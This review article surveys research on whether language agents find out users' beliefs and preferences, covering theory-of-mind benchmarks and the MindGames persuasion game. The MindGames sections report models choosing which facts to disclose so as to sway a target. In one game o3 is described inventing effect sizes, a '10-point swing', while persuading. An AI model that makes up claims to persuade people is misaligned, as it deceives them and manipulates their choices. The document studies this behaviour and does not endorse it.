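# Whether language agents ask about people's beliefs and preferences before acting on them

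## What it takes to find out what someone thinks or wants

A language agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages, calling tools, buying things, or changing code. It usually does this for someone, and that person has seldom told it all their relevant beliefs and preferences. Researchers have begun to test whether agents find out the rest before they act.

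A small office task illustrates most of the difficulty of finding out what someone wants. An analyst asks an agent for a report on a company's second quarter. Many companies end their financial year in a month other than December, so their second quarter is not April to June, and the analyst has not said whether to use the financial year or the calendar year. The agent can produce an accurate, well-sourced table for either period, but only one will be useful to the analyst.

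### Beliefs, preferences and missing facts

The date on which the company's financial year ends is a fact about the world, so an agent can look it up in the company's filings without asking the analyst. Agents still make mistakes with facts of this kind. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for financial look-ups, includes a question about the gun maker Smith & Wesson's fourth fiscal quarter of 2015. The common error was to fetch the fourth calendar quarter, although the company's financial year ends in April, which puts the fiscal quarter near the start of 2015. The question contained the word "fiscal", so the agent didn't need to ask the user which quarter was meant.

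The analyst's choice of calendar is a preference that no filing contains. The analyst may also have a belief on the subject, for instance that this company's second quarter ends in June. A helpful agent tries to satisfy the preference, but it checks the belief against the facts before relying on it, because a belief, unlike a preference, can be false.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a case where a user's false belief leads to the wrong request. A user's program stops with an error about a missing module. The user concludes that a software package is absent and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the package would not fix the error. Asking "what would you like me to do?" would not help either, since the user would repeat the request. In an exploratory study of recorded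 coding sessions, the same team judged about 47% of user instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and found that agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes instructions that left out details, so it does not measure how common false beliefs are.

Some facts about the world are available only from the user, such as whether a patient's pain came on suddenly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, built 5,251 problems with missing facts, in fields from logic to medicine, and distinguish these gaps from ambiguity. A model could be good at collecting facts about a case but poor at learning what somebody wants, so results on one do not necessarily apply to the other. For agents that search the web and write long reports, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, instead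 draw the practical line between uncertainty that more searching can settle and information that has to come from the user.

People may also not have formed a preference yet. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes users who have an answer in mind but haven't stated it from users who have never formed one. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and be able to point at examples, but be unable to write down the criteria. Someone with only a vague health question needs a conversation to work out what they want to know. If the analyst has never thought about fiscal calendars, asking "which do you want?" may produce an arbitrary answer, and showing two sample tables may work better.

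### Ask, infer or assume

An agent that doesn't know what a person believes or prefers can ask them, infer the answer from their behaviour or the situation, or assume one. If the agent is helping an analyst with a report, asking interrupts the analyst for a moment, or delays the report for hours if the analyst is in a meeting. The agent can avoid this by inferring the answer, if it has the evidence to do so.

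Ruan and colleagues describe inference about a belief as Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) × P(b | o, g)

Here b is a candidate belief, o is what the user has seen, g is the request, and τ is the conversation so far. The last term is how plausible the belief was before the conversation, and the term before it is how well the belief would explain what the user then said and did. They offer this as a picture of the task and do not claim that models compute it. The same arithmetic works for preferences. Suppose the analyst initially seems equally likely to want fiscal or calendar quarters, but their last report used fiscal ones. If 90% of people who want fiscal quarters have such a history, and 30% of people who want calendar quarters do, the odds of "fiscal" become three to one, or 75%. Whether 75% is good enough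 depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns the answer first, weighed against the time, effort or money it takes to learn it.

Assuming means settling on a default without evidence about this person. An agent can do it openly or silently. Under the grading rules of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, an agent may assume a calendar year if the instructions specify no fiscal calendar, provided it states the assumption. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, whereas Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. If an agent silently assumes that a traveller has a car, someone who relies on public transport might book a room before discovering that the plan requires driving.

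When an agent states an assumption, the reader can catch a mistake, but the assumption may still be wrong. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and sorted the agents' responses into those that asked about the missing details, those that stated an assumption and those that showed no sign of noticing. In three of four conditions, quality fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing. This is probably because agents notice the larger gaps, so the comparison does not prove that stating an assumption does harm.

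Inferring and assuming are hard to tell apart in practice. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents remember how a user likes to be dealt with, labels it "infer" when an agent picks a defensible default from the records and proceeds. It also separates asking about a missing fact from asking for permission to go ahead. This distinction matters when counting questions, because "shall I send it now?" raises an agent's ask rate (the share of runs with at least one question to the user) without telling the agent anything about people's calendars.

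In 1999, Eric Horvitz warned about software agents' "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users". *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores assistants on how far they support users' agency, cites his warning and treats asking a clarifying question as generally better than guessing.

### Theory of mind, and the difference between watching and taking part

Theory of mind is the ability to explain, predict or influence behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Psychologists have mostly studied how people use it for prediction. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that this focus leaves out much of what theory of mind is for. They define it as a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires combine to produce actions and feelings. People use such a model to change minds as well as to predict behaviour.

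In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north, either by reasoning about his belief or just by having learned that he goes wherever he last saw the truck.

Suppose Grace wants to get Harold to his lunch, and he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. His using that door predicts very well that he will go south, but urging him through it would achieve nothing, because his belief would be unchanged and he would turn north once outside. Grace has to work out that the belief drives his behaviour and choose an action that changes it, such as telling him to look out of the south window. She could also rely on habit and repeat whatever worked before, but that fails when the goal or the circumstances are new.

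Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, take the term planning theory of mind from this work. It means using a causal model of another's mind to plan actions that change what that person believes or does. They point out that the subject in standard tests is a spectator, who reads about a character and answers a question. A participant also has to find out what the other person thinks and wants, because no passage supplies it. For example, someone who wants to persuade a friend to go vegan would do well to find out whether the friend cares about animals, the climate or time spent cooking. Grace already knows what Harold thinks and wants, but an agent that lacks this knowledge has to plan how to get it.

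*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that using theory of mind takes two steps, deciding whether the situation calls for it and then reasoning correctly about the other mind. The usual spectator tests miss the first step because they make that decision obvious. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, how many layers of "she thinks that he thinks" each question in two such benchmarks required, its answers were nearly perfect. The request for a quarterly report looks like a question about a company, so nothing in it signals that theory of mind is needed.

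An agent that succeeds at the second step may not act on the result either. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes a distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting what another will do) and functional theory of mind (adapting to that prediction). In rock-paper-scissors, a player with only the literal kind can say that an opponent always plays rock and still lose by playing scissors.

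### The steps of an inquiry

Finding out by asking takes five steps. Suppose someone requests a quarterly table without saying whether they mean calendar or fiscal quarters. The agent has to notice the ambiguity, decide whether it is worth a question, and choose a question that will settle it, such as "Do you mean the company's fiscal quarters?" rather than "Could you give me more details?", which probably won't. It then has to understand the reply, which may be "same as last time", and deliver a table that follows it. After each answer, the agent decides again whether to keep asking.

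Research groups divide the process into different steps. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives one model three roles: deciding whether to ask another question, asking it, and composing the result. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework of agent abilities, ranks detecting that an instruction is incomplete below eliciting the full specification. Huang and colleagues measure which facts a model requests, when it stops asking, and how it uses what it learns.

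The steps are worth examining separately because the final result doesn't show how well an agent did each one. In MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. High accuracy on that benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model asks good questions, and neither does a high ask rate. Of the 609 questions that models asked in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

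### Harnesses and simulated users

Whether an agent can ask at all depends partly on the software around the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and loops through the task. The harness may include a tool for questioning the user. Song and colleagues gave their agents four tools: web search, a Python interpreter, a way to ask the user, and a way to submit the answer. If the harness provides no way to ask, we can't infer anything about the model from the agent's failure to do so.

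Agents may also be limited in the kinds of questions they can ask. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ambiguous questions about company accounts and lets them ask only yes-or-no questions. One item asks for Meta's operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its apps segment.

The user an agent questions is usually simulated, in most cases by another language model. The simulator's instructions affect how much the agent can learn by asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to answer only the one thing asked, in under 20 words, and to push back when a question is vague. A sample answer to "Which year?" is "Fiscal year 2019." This setup favors precise questions and is stricter than many real people, who would volunteer the year along with other details.

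Song and colleagues aimed for realism instead, drawing their simulated users' writing styles from real conversations. Human raters scored the messages between 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5 for naturalness, fit and consistency. But simulated users that sound natural can still give unreliable answers. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details absent from the task, and 9% conflicted with it. An agent can lose marks for believing a conflicting answer, and cases with one scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others.

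### Capability and disposition

An agent that did not ask about the calendar may have been unable to frame the question, or able but not inclined to ask it. A capability is what the agent can do when the situation demands it, while a disposition to inquire is how readily it asks without being told to. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, about how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked about the device and GPT gave instructions for several devices, though both models could have done either.

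Such tendencies seem fairly stable. Song and colleagues profiled each model on 23 kinds of behaviour using half of their tasks, and could then identify the model from its behaviour on the other half about 90% of the time. Asking is only part of that profile, so this is indirect evidence about asking. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observation, because what models said they usually do matched what they most often did on 51% of the dimensions, where random choice would give 33%.

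Researchers run several versions of the same task to separate an agent's ability to find out what someone thinks or wants from its inclination to do so. In the hidden condition, the agent must find out the person's mental state, while in the revealed condition it has that information from the start. The MindGames persuasion experiments of Moore and colleagues use both conditions. Low scores in both suggest that the agent has trouble using the information. A low score in only the hidden condition suggests that it has trouble getting the information, but cannot show whether it failed to ask, asked badly or misread the reply. A forced-question version, which requires the agent to ask before it answers, narrows this down. If the agent scores higher in this version than in the hidden condition, it was able to ask useful questions but was not choosing to.

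*InteractComp* (2025) obtained that result with GPT-5, a 2025 model, on ambiguous search queries. Its accuracy went from 20% to 40% when it had to ask eight questions. With the full context supplied it reached about 68%, so forcing closed less than half of the gap. Wang and colleagues ran the same three versions on their accounting questions, with a very different outcome:

| Model | Free to ask | Forced to ask four times | Intended meaning supplied |
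|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2% | 1.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 0.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The last column shows that the models could find the right figure once they knew which one the user meant. The fall in the middle column is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues connect it with earlier findings that models get lost in long conversations. Yes-or-no replies alone cannot explain the contrast with *InteractComp*, which also used them by default. Forcing models to ask more questions also changes the length and course of the conversation, so a fall doesn't show whether they had unused ability, though a rise is good evidence that they did.

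The questions a model chooses to ask are even weaker evidence. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on flawed requests about images. It found that OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) rarely chose to ask a question, although the questions models did ask were highly accurate. The models may have asked only when the problem was obvious, so the study added a version in which they had to ask a question first. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, similarly found that agents scored nearly perfectly on how they phrased their questions but often failed to recognize when one was needed.

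Instructions can also get models to use an ability to infer that they otherwise leave unused. Ruan and colleagues gave models the same requests twice, once asking only for help and once telling them to first work out the user's beliefs and background and then use them. The added instruction revealed nothing about the user and didn't require the models to ask questions. Solution quality rose by an average of 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly 12 for Qwen3.8-27B, both 2026 models.

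## How well models use mental states they are given

Finding out what a person thinks helps an agent only if it can use the answer. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with stories that contain all the information needed to work out a character's beliefs.

### The false-belief test

In the classic story, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Anyone who answers "the box" has confused Sally's belief with the facts. Questions get harder when they ask about one person's beliefs about another's beliefs. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is a second-order question, and some benchmarks go up to the fourth order.

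Early language models did well on such stories but could fail after small changes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski used forty newly written false-belief tasks, which models could not have memorised, and GPT-4 (2023) solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small edits that removed the false belief. In one original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 (2022) failed to recognise that the character could now see the popcorn. *FANToM* (2023), which tests belief tracking in conversations that people join and leave, concluded from the evidence then available that models had not yet reached human level. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 models with downloadable parameters and found that larger ones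 were more sensitive to what a character could know, according to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026).

### Knowing the belief and predicting the behaviour

A model can identify a character's belief and still fail to predict the behaviour that follows from it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) measures this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three two-option questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see the mould through the can.

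| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Several of the judgment scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that models systematically judge Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. GPT-4o's written reasoning on another story shows the same error. Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox but doesn't know there is a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control because the box contained a dangerous snake.

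Part of the judgment gap may come from the word "reasonable", which a model could take as asking whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. The behaviour questions don't have this problem, and GPT-5 still got more than a third of them wrong.

Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgment. A general system prompt telling GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state left its behaviour score roughly unchanged, at 47.3%.

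*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests whether three small open models lack the ability to infer behaviour from belief, or have it and don't use it. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding a brief round of training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Ordinary testing therefore understates what the model can achieve. But Saxena and colleagues point out that the help may have supplied some of the missing knowledge, so the gains don't show that the model had it all along. Showing Llama a related question with its answer raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but cut its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

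Gu and colleagues had measured the same Llama model at 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment, so the size of the gap evidently depends on how one prompts the model and scores its answers. Still, both teams found a large drop from awareness to behaviour.

### Choosing an action

An agent usually has to choose an action without anyone first asking it about beliefs. In *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) built a test of this, Thinking for Doing, from about 500 stories in ToMi, a benchmark modelled on the Sally-Anne test. In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from the cupboard to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The model must choose which man to help by telling him where the suit is. The correct choice is Owen, because Nathan already knows.

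GPT-4 (2023) answered 93% of the original belief questions correctly but chose the right person only 50% of the time. Random choice would be right 26% of the time, and people scored about 90%. PaLM 2 Unicorn (2023), a Google model, answered 87% of the belief questions correctly but chose the right person only 30% of the time.

The team then gave the models different hints to find out where they went wrong. Adding "Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard" to the story helped greatly, and so did saying that the useful information was about an item's location. Stating background assumptions, such as that the cupboard and the basket are in the same room, made little difference. The models mainly struggled to pick out the relevant inference from the many they could have drawn from the story. Prompting GPT-4 to foresee problems the characters might face, and then consider which action would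 help, raised its score to 71% without any hint about Owen. This fits Wagner and colleagues' argument that deciding to reason about a mind is a separate step from reasoning about it correctly.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested action over repeated rounds. They introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, and scored the literal kind by the share of correct predictions and the functional kind by regret, the reward an agent gives up by not playing the best response:

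regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is the reward from the best possible play in round t, and rₜ is the reward the agent got. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays the same move for 100 rounds. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and random play has an average regret of 1.

Llama 2 70B (2023) predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97, hardly better than random play. Mixtral 8x7B (2023) predicted about as accurately and had a lower regret of 0.54. A simple learning program that keeps a table of past moves had a regret of 0.083.

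The researchers asked for the prediction and the move separately, so the model didn't have its prediction in view when it chose. Putting the prediction into Mixtral's prompt still left its regret at 0.64. Llama 3 70B (2024) had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move.

Models trained to reason at length did better in some cases. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (2025) had a regret of 0.074 against the repetitive opponent, lower than the simple program's, although it predicted only 63.7% of the moves. When the opponent reacted to the agent's own play, regret rose to 0.91. The harness can also matter. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), poker agents built up models of their opponents over long sessions, but only when they had persistent memory.

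### Bringing about a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026) reversed the Sally and Anne test. The agent had to make someone hold a given belief by acting rather than talking. It could move people in and out of rooms, move objects, and change an object's state. For example, to make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, the agent can let her watch the clock go into the cupboard, send her out of the room, and then take the clock out. Harder goals involved several beliefs at once, or one person's belief about another's belief.

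The study covered 600 tasks in five settings, including a hotel and a hospital. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the goal came true and had to answer every question about it correctly. The results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief were:

| Model | Answering the questions | Bringing about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 77% | 80% |
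| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 84% | 34% |

Two older Claude Haiku models (2024) failed almost everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the group at answering questions but the worst of these four at acting, so ranking the models by their answers would have given a misleading picture of how well they act. GPT-5 had no such gap. It also brought about the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it answered the questions wrong. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models as agents may suit them to tasks where they have to act.

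Forty people also did the tasks, using a click-and-drag interface, after passing two simple screening tasks. GPT-5 was the only model that did better than they did, although its success varied more across settings than theirs.

This is good evidence that a 2025 model could plan around other people's beliefs, but the environment made that easier than it is in real life. The characters obeyed every instruction and did nothing on their own initiative. The agent controlled what each of them saw, so it could infer their beliefs from its own moves and didn't have to seek that information. The tasks also didn't cover desires or intentions, which matter at least as much as beliefs to an agent working for someone.

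### Whether high scores show understanding

A model could answer questions about these stories correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models (2024), rewarding correct answers in the required format. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o. As the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a benchmark called Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, its responses became 88% shorter. The smallest model did just as well on the fourth-order questions, scoring 88.2%, when it was trained on the answers alone, without reasoning.

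A model that gives short responses may still be reasoning internally, but a simpler explanation is that it has learned a shortcut. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that one rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions, and 99% of its third- and fourth-order questions: the answer is where the object was when the outermost character in the question left. A model that has learned this rule can ignore all the beliefs in between.

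Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found what looks like the same rule. After training on Hi-ToM, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions and 73.3% on first-order ones. A model that followed the chain of beliefs should score higher on first-order questions, because the chain is shorter. On OpenToM, a benchmark outside the training data, none of their trained models scored significantly higher than the untrained model's 59.2%.

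Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight benchmarks they checked, including FANToM and ToMi. Thinking for Doing took its stories from ToMi, so GPT-4's 93% on the belief questions may overstate how well it followed the stories. If so, some of the fall to 50% reflects how easy the belief questions were. It is harder to attribute the low scores on SimpleToM's behaviour questions to shortcuts, because a shortcut would have raised them.

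Training may still teach more than tricks. When Zhong and colleagues used benchmarks without shortcuts and had the model reason before answering, Qwen2.5-7B's score on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 89.1%, and the skill carried over to unfamiliar material better than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues' larger models also kept writing out who knew what, and the models' reasoning helped a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answer correctly.

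### How far the claim holds for 2026 models

The strongest models reason well about mental states they are given when the text establishes who knows what and the task makes clear whose knowledge matters. Models also did well in the revealed condition of MindGames, which lists the other party's beliefs and values. This holds much less well for smaller models, and for tasks where the model has to realise by itself that somebody's ignorance matters.

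*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) shows where performance starts to fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) and 13 other models. Two copies of a model play a game in which both must pick the same word from a list of four, without communicating. Each player has a profession. For a baker and a firefighter, the words might be "bread", "hose", "heat" and "time": one for each profession, one loosely related to both, and a common word related to neither. The prompt always tells both players exactly who knows whose profession.

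If both know, they should settle on "heat". If only the baker knows, the baker should pick "hose", because the firefighter has no reason to think of baking. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly 100% of the time in both versions. Most of the other models succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time when only one player knew, usually because the informed player did not account for the partner knowing less. Models made the same mistake about Mary and the mouldy chips.

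If neither player knows the other's profession, both should pick "time". Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly at this unless prompted to think about the other player's identity and knowledge. In most failures, at least one player chose a word that fitted its own profession.

The experiment used only ten sets of professions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenarios, which may have given that model an advantage. Some failures may reflect disagreement about the best word, since "time" is a less obvious choice than "heat". Still, the last version is the closest to an agent's first exchange with a stranger, except that an agent can usually ask questions.

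## The MindGames experiments: persuading someone whose beliefs and values are hidden

In most of the tests described so far, the model is told what the other person has seen or knows. In MindGames, a persuasion game, the model may have to ask. The persuader's screen shows the other party's beliefs and values in the revealed condition but omits them in the hidden condition.

### How the game works

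Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built the game to test planning theory of mind, the skill Grace needed to get Harold to his lunch. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on three attributes. In the AI policy version these are safety, development speed and public trust, and other versions cover the Moon, ocean energy, education and school lunches. The persuader knows all nine effects and has eight messages, of up to 300 characters each, to persuade the target to support one particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of the effects.

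The target is a program. It has a value for each attribute: +1 if it likes it, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it doesn't care. It scores each proposal p by adding up value times effect over the attributes a that it knows about:

V(p) = Σ v(a) × u(p, a)

u is +1 if the proposal raises the attribute, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it has no effect. The target picks the proposal with the highest score, and if the top proposals tie, it stays with the one it initially preferred. It believes every fact the persuader gives it. It truthfully answers questions about what it knows or values, but it volunteers nothing. The researchers count these questions as appeals, and they count giving the target a fact about a proposal as a disclosure.

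In an invented round, the persuader wants the target to choose A, and the proposals have these effects on safety and speed:

| Proposal | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | raises |
| B | raises | raises |
| C | lowers | raises |

The target likes safety and speed and ignores trust. At the start it knows that C raises speed. It doesn't know that C lowers safety, that A raises speed, or that B raises both. Its scores change as the persuader gives it facts:

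| What the persuader has told it | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | +1 | C |
| A raises speed, C lowers safety | +1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B raises safety and speed | +1 | +2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by disclosing two facts and loses by disclosing all four. The researchers generated every round of the real game to work like this. They needed a third proposal because otherwise a persuader could win by telling the target everything.

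Which two facts will persuade the target depends on its values. Suppose the target likes speed but dislikes safety, as some targets in the game do. It knows that B raises speed, so it starts with B. It doesn't know that B also raises safety, that A raises speed, or that C raises speed and lowers safety. If the persuader says that A raises speed and C lowers safety, as before, all three proposals score +1 and the target stays with B. The fact about C counted against it in the earlier round but now counts in its favour. The persuader should instead say that A raises speed and B raises safety, which leaves A on +1 and the other two on 0. In the hidden condition, the persuader's screen doesn't show whether the target likes or dislikes safety, so the persuader has to ask.

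Disclosing facts at random rarely works. Of the nine facts, the target must hear two, must not hear two others, and can safely hear the remaining five. If the persuader draws n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both useful facts then come up. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n is six. For games against the program, the researchers set the chance level slightly higher, at 10%.

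### People and o1-preview

The 2025 study recruited 124 people, who played about 400 games and earned a dollar for each win. The main model was OpenAI's o1-preview (2024), a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it replies. In the revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22% of theirs. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, 11 points more than o1-preview. The model's win rate in that condition wasn't reliably above chance, and other figures in the paper imply a rate anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

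DeepSeek-R1 (2025), another reasoning model, won around 70% of its games in the revealed condition. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (all 2024) won 20% or less. In the hidden condition, all of these models did about as badly as o1-preview. Reasoning at length evidently helped a model use the target's values but not discover them.

People and o1-preview differed from their first messages, in which o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts and people about 0.5. On average, people asked about one of the target's values and 1.7 of the facts it might know, while o1-preview asked about 0.6 of each. Over a whole game, people asked about everything the target knew and valued in around 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. These figures include questions like "What is your top choice?", which relate to both knowledge and values without fully revealing either. Excluding such questions lowers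 everyone's rate, but people still ask more.

People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models' success rates were about the same after one message as after eight.

When o1-preview did win a hidden game, it seems to have been mostly by luck. In one winning game, it wrote "I understand that public trust is important to you" to a target that disliked public trust. The target switched to the model's proposal after that message, and o1-preview didn't ask which attributes mattered to the target until two messages later.

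A persuader can also disclose so much that the target learns which proposal is best for it, and then nothing will change the target's choice. o1-preview did this in about an eighth of its hidden games and almost never in revealed ones. It lost at least four in five hidden games, so most of its losses must have another cause, probably that it never found the two useful facts.

The human results are also puzzling, because people won no more often in the revealed condition than in the hidden one, even though knowing the target's values should make the game much easier. Some participants won every game and others won none, and the researchers suspect that people had trouble taking in the instructions. The researchers also had to rerun the revealed condition for people later because of an error. People had an advantage over the models because they could remember earlier games. They could play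 up to five, and some started winning after the first.

### Getting the models to ask

Moore and colleagues then changed the hidden game in four ways, each more explicit than the last about asking, and had the models play 20 games of each version:

- The model deals with an automated system that screens laboratory experiments involving rare metals. The instructions avoid words like "think" and "believe".
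- A hint tells the model that it might ask what the target knows and values.
- The model sees a sample game in which the persuader asks about both and then discloses as little as possible.
- The model fills in a form instead of writing messages, and marks what it wants to ask and what it wants to disclose.

All four changes made o1-preview ask about the full range of the target's knowledge and values in more games, but only two clearly raised its win rate. That rate rose from 20% to 60% with the sample game and to 80% with the form, about as high as in the revealed condition. The hint made it ask more but didn't help it win, perhaps because it still disclosed facts before it had the answers. DeepSeek-R1 asked more and won more only when it had the form.

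GPT-4o and the Llama models asked more in every version, in up to 100% of games in some, but didn't win more. This fits their low scores in the revealed condition, because a model that can't win when it is shown the target's values has little to gain by asking for them.

These figures come from very few games. An 80% score is 16 wins out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 90%. In the ordinary game, GPT-4o reads each message to work out what the persuader has asked or disclosed, and the program replies on that basis. The form makes this step unnecessary, so o1-preview may have improved partly because GPT-4o could no longer misread its messages, and not only because the form drew its attention to asking.

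After seeing one perfect sample game, o1-preview won about twice as often as people did. The sample game makes this comparison less clear. A person playing a second game has also already seen one, though probably not a perfect one.

### o3 against the same program

In 2026 Moore and colleagues ran the original game with OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and compared it with the human games from the year before. o3 won 65% of its revealed games and 6% of its hidden ones, so a newer reasoning model still did far worse in the hidden condition. The paper's first abstract, from February 2026, called o3's hidden-condition performance below chance. The revised paper calls it no better than chance, since 6% isn't significantly different from the chance rate of 10%.

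o3 did ask questions. It made 4.7 appeals per hidden game, compared with 6.1 for people. It differed from them more in how much it disclosed, at 5.3 disclosures per game against people's 2.5. By the formula above, someone who disclosed five or six facts at random would win about 7.5% of the time. o3's 6% is therefore roughly what we would expect if the answers to its questions had no influence on what it told the target. Two or three random disclosures would win only 2 to 5% of the time. People won 29%, so many of them must have chosen their facts with care.

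o3 also changed its approach less between conditions. When people could read the target's values, they cut their appeals from 6.1 to 3.4 per game. o3 went from 4.7 to 3.3, and still made 4.0 disclosures.

In one game that o3 lost, it asked about the target's preferences too late. It first said that its proposal would increase both development speed and public trust, and three messages later it asked whether the target liked those effects. The target disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, which might have worked on a person but couldn't work on the target, which was a program. Later o3 made up sizes for the effects, including a "10-point swing" in safety, and these had no effect either.

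### Human targets

People might be persuaded in ways that the program can't be, so the 2026 study also included two experiments with human targets. In Experiment 2 the researchers assigned the targets values, such as liking safety and disliking speed, and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In Experiment 3 the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The targets didn't know until afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or to o3.

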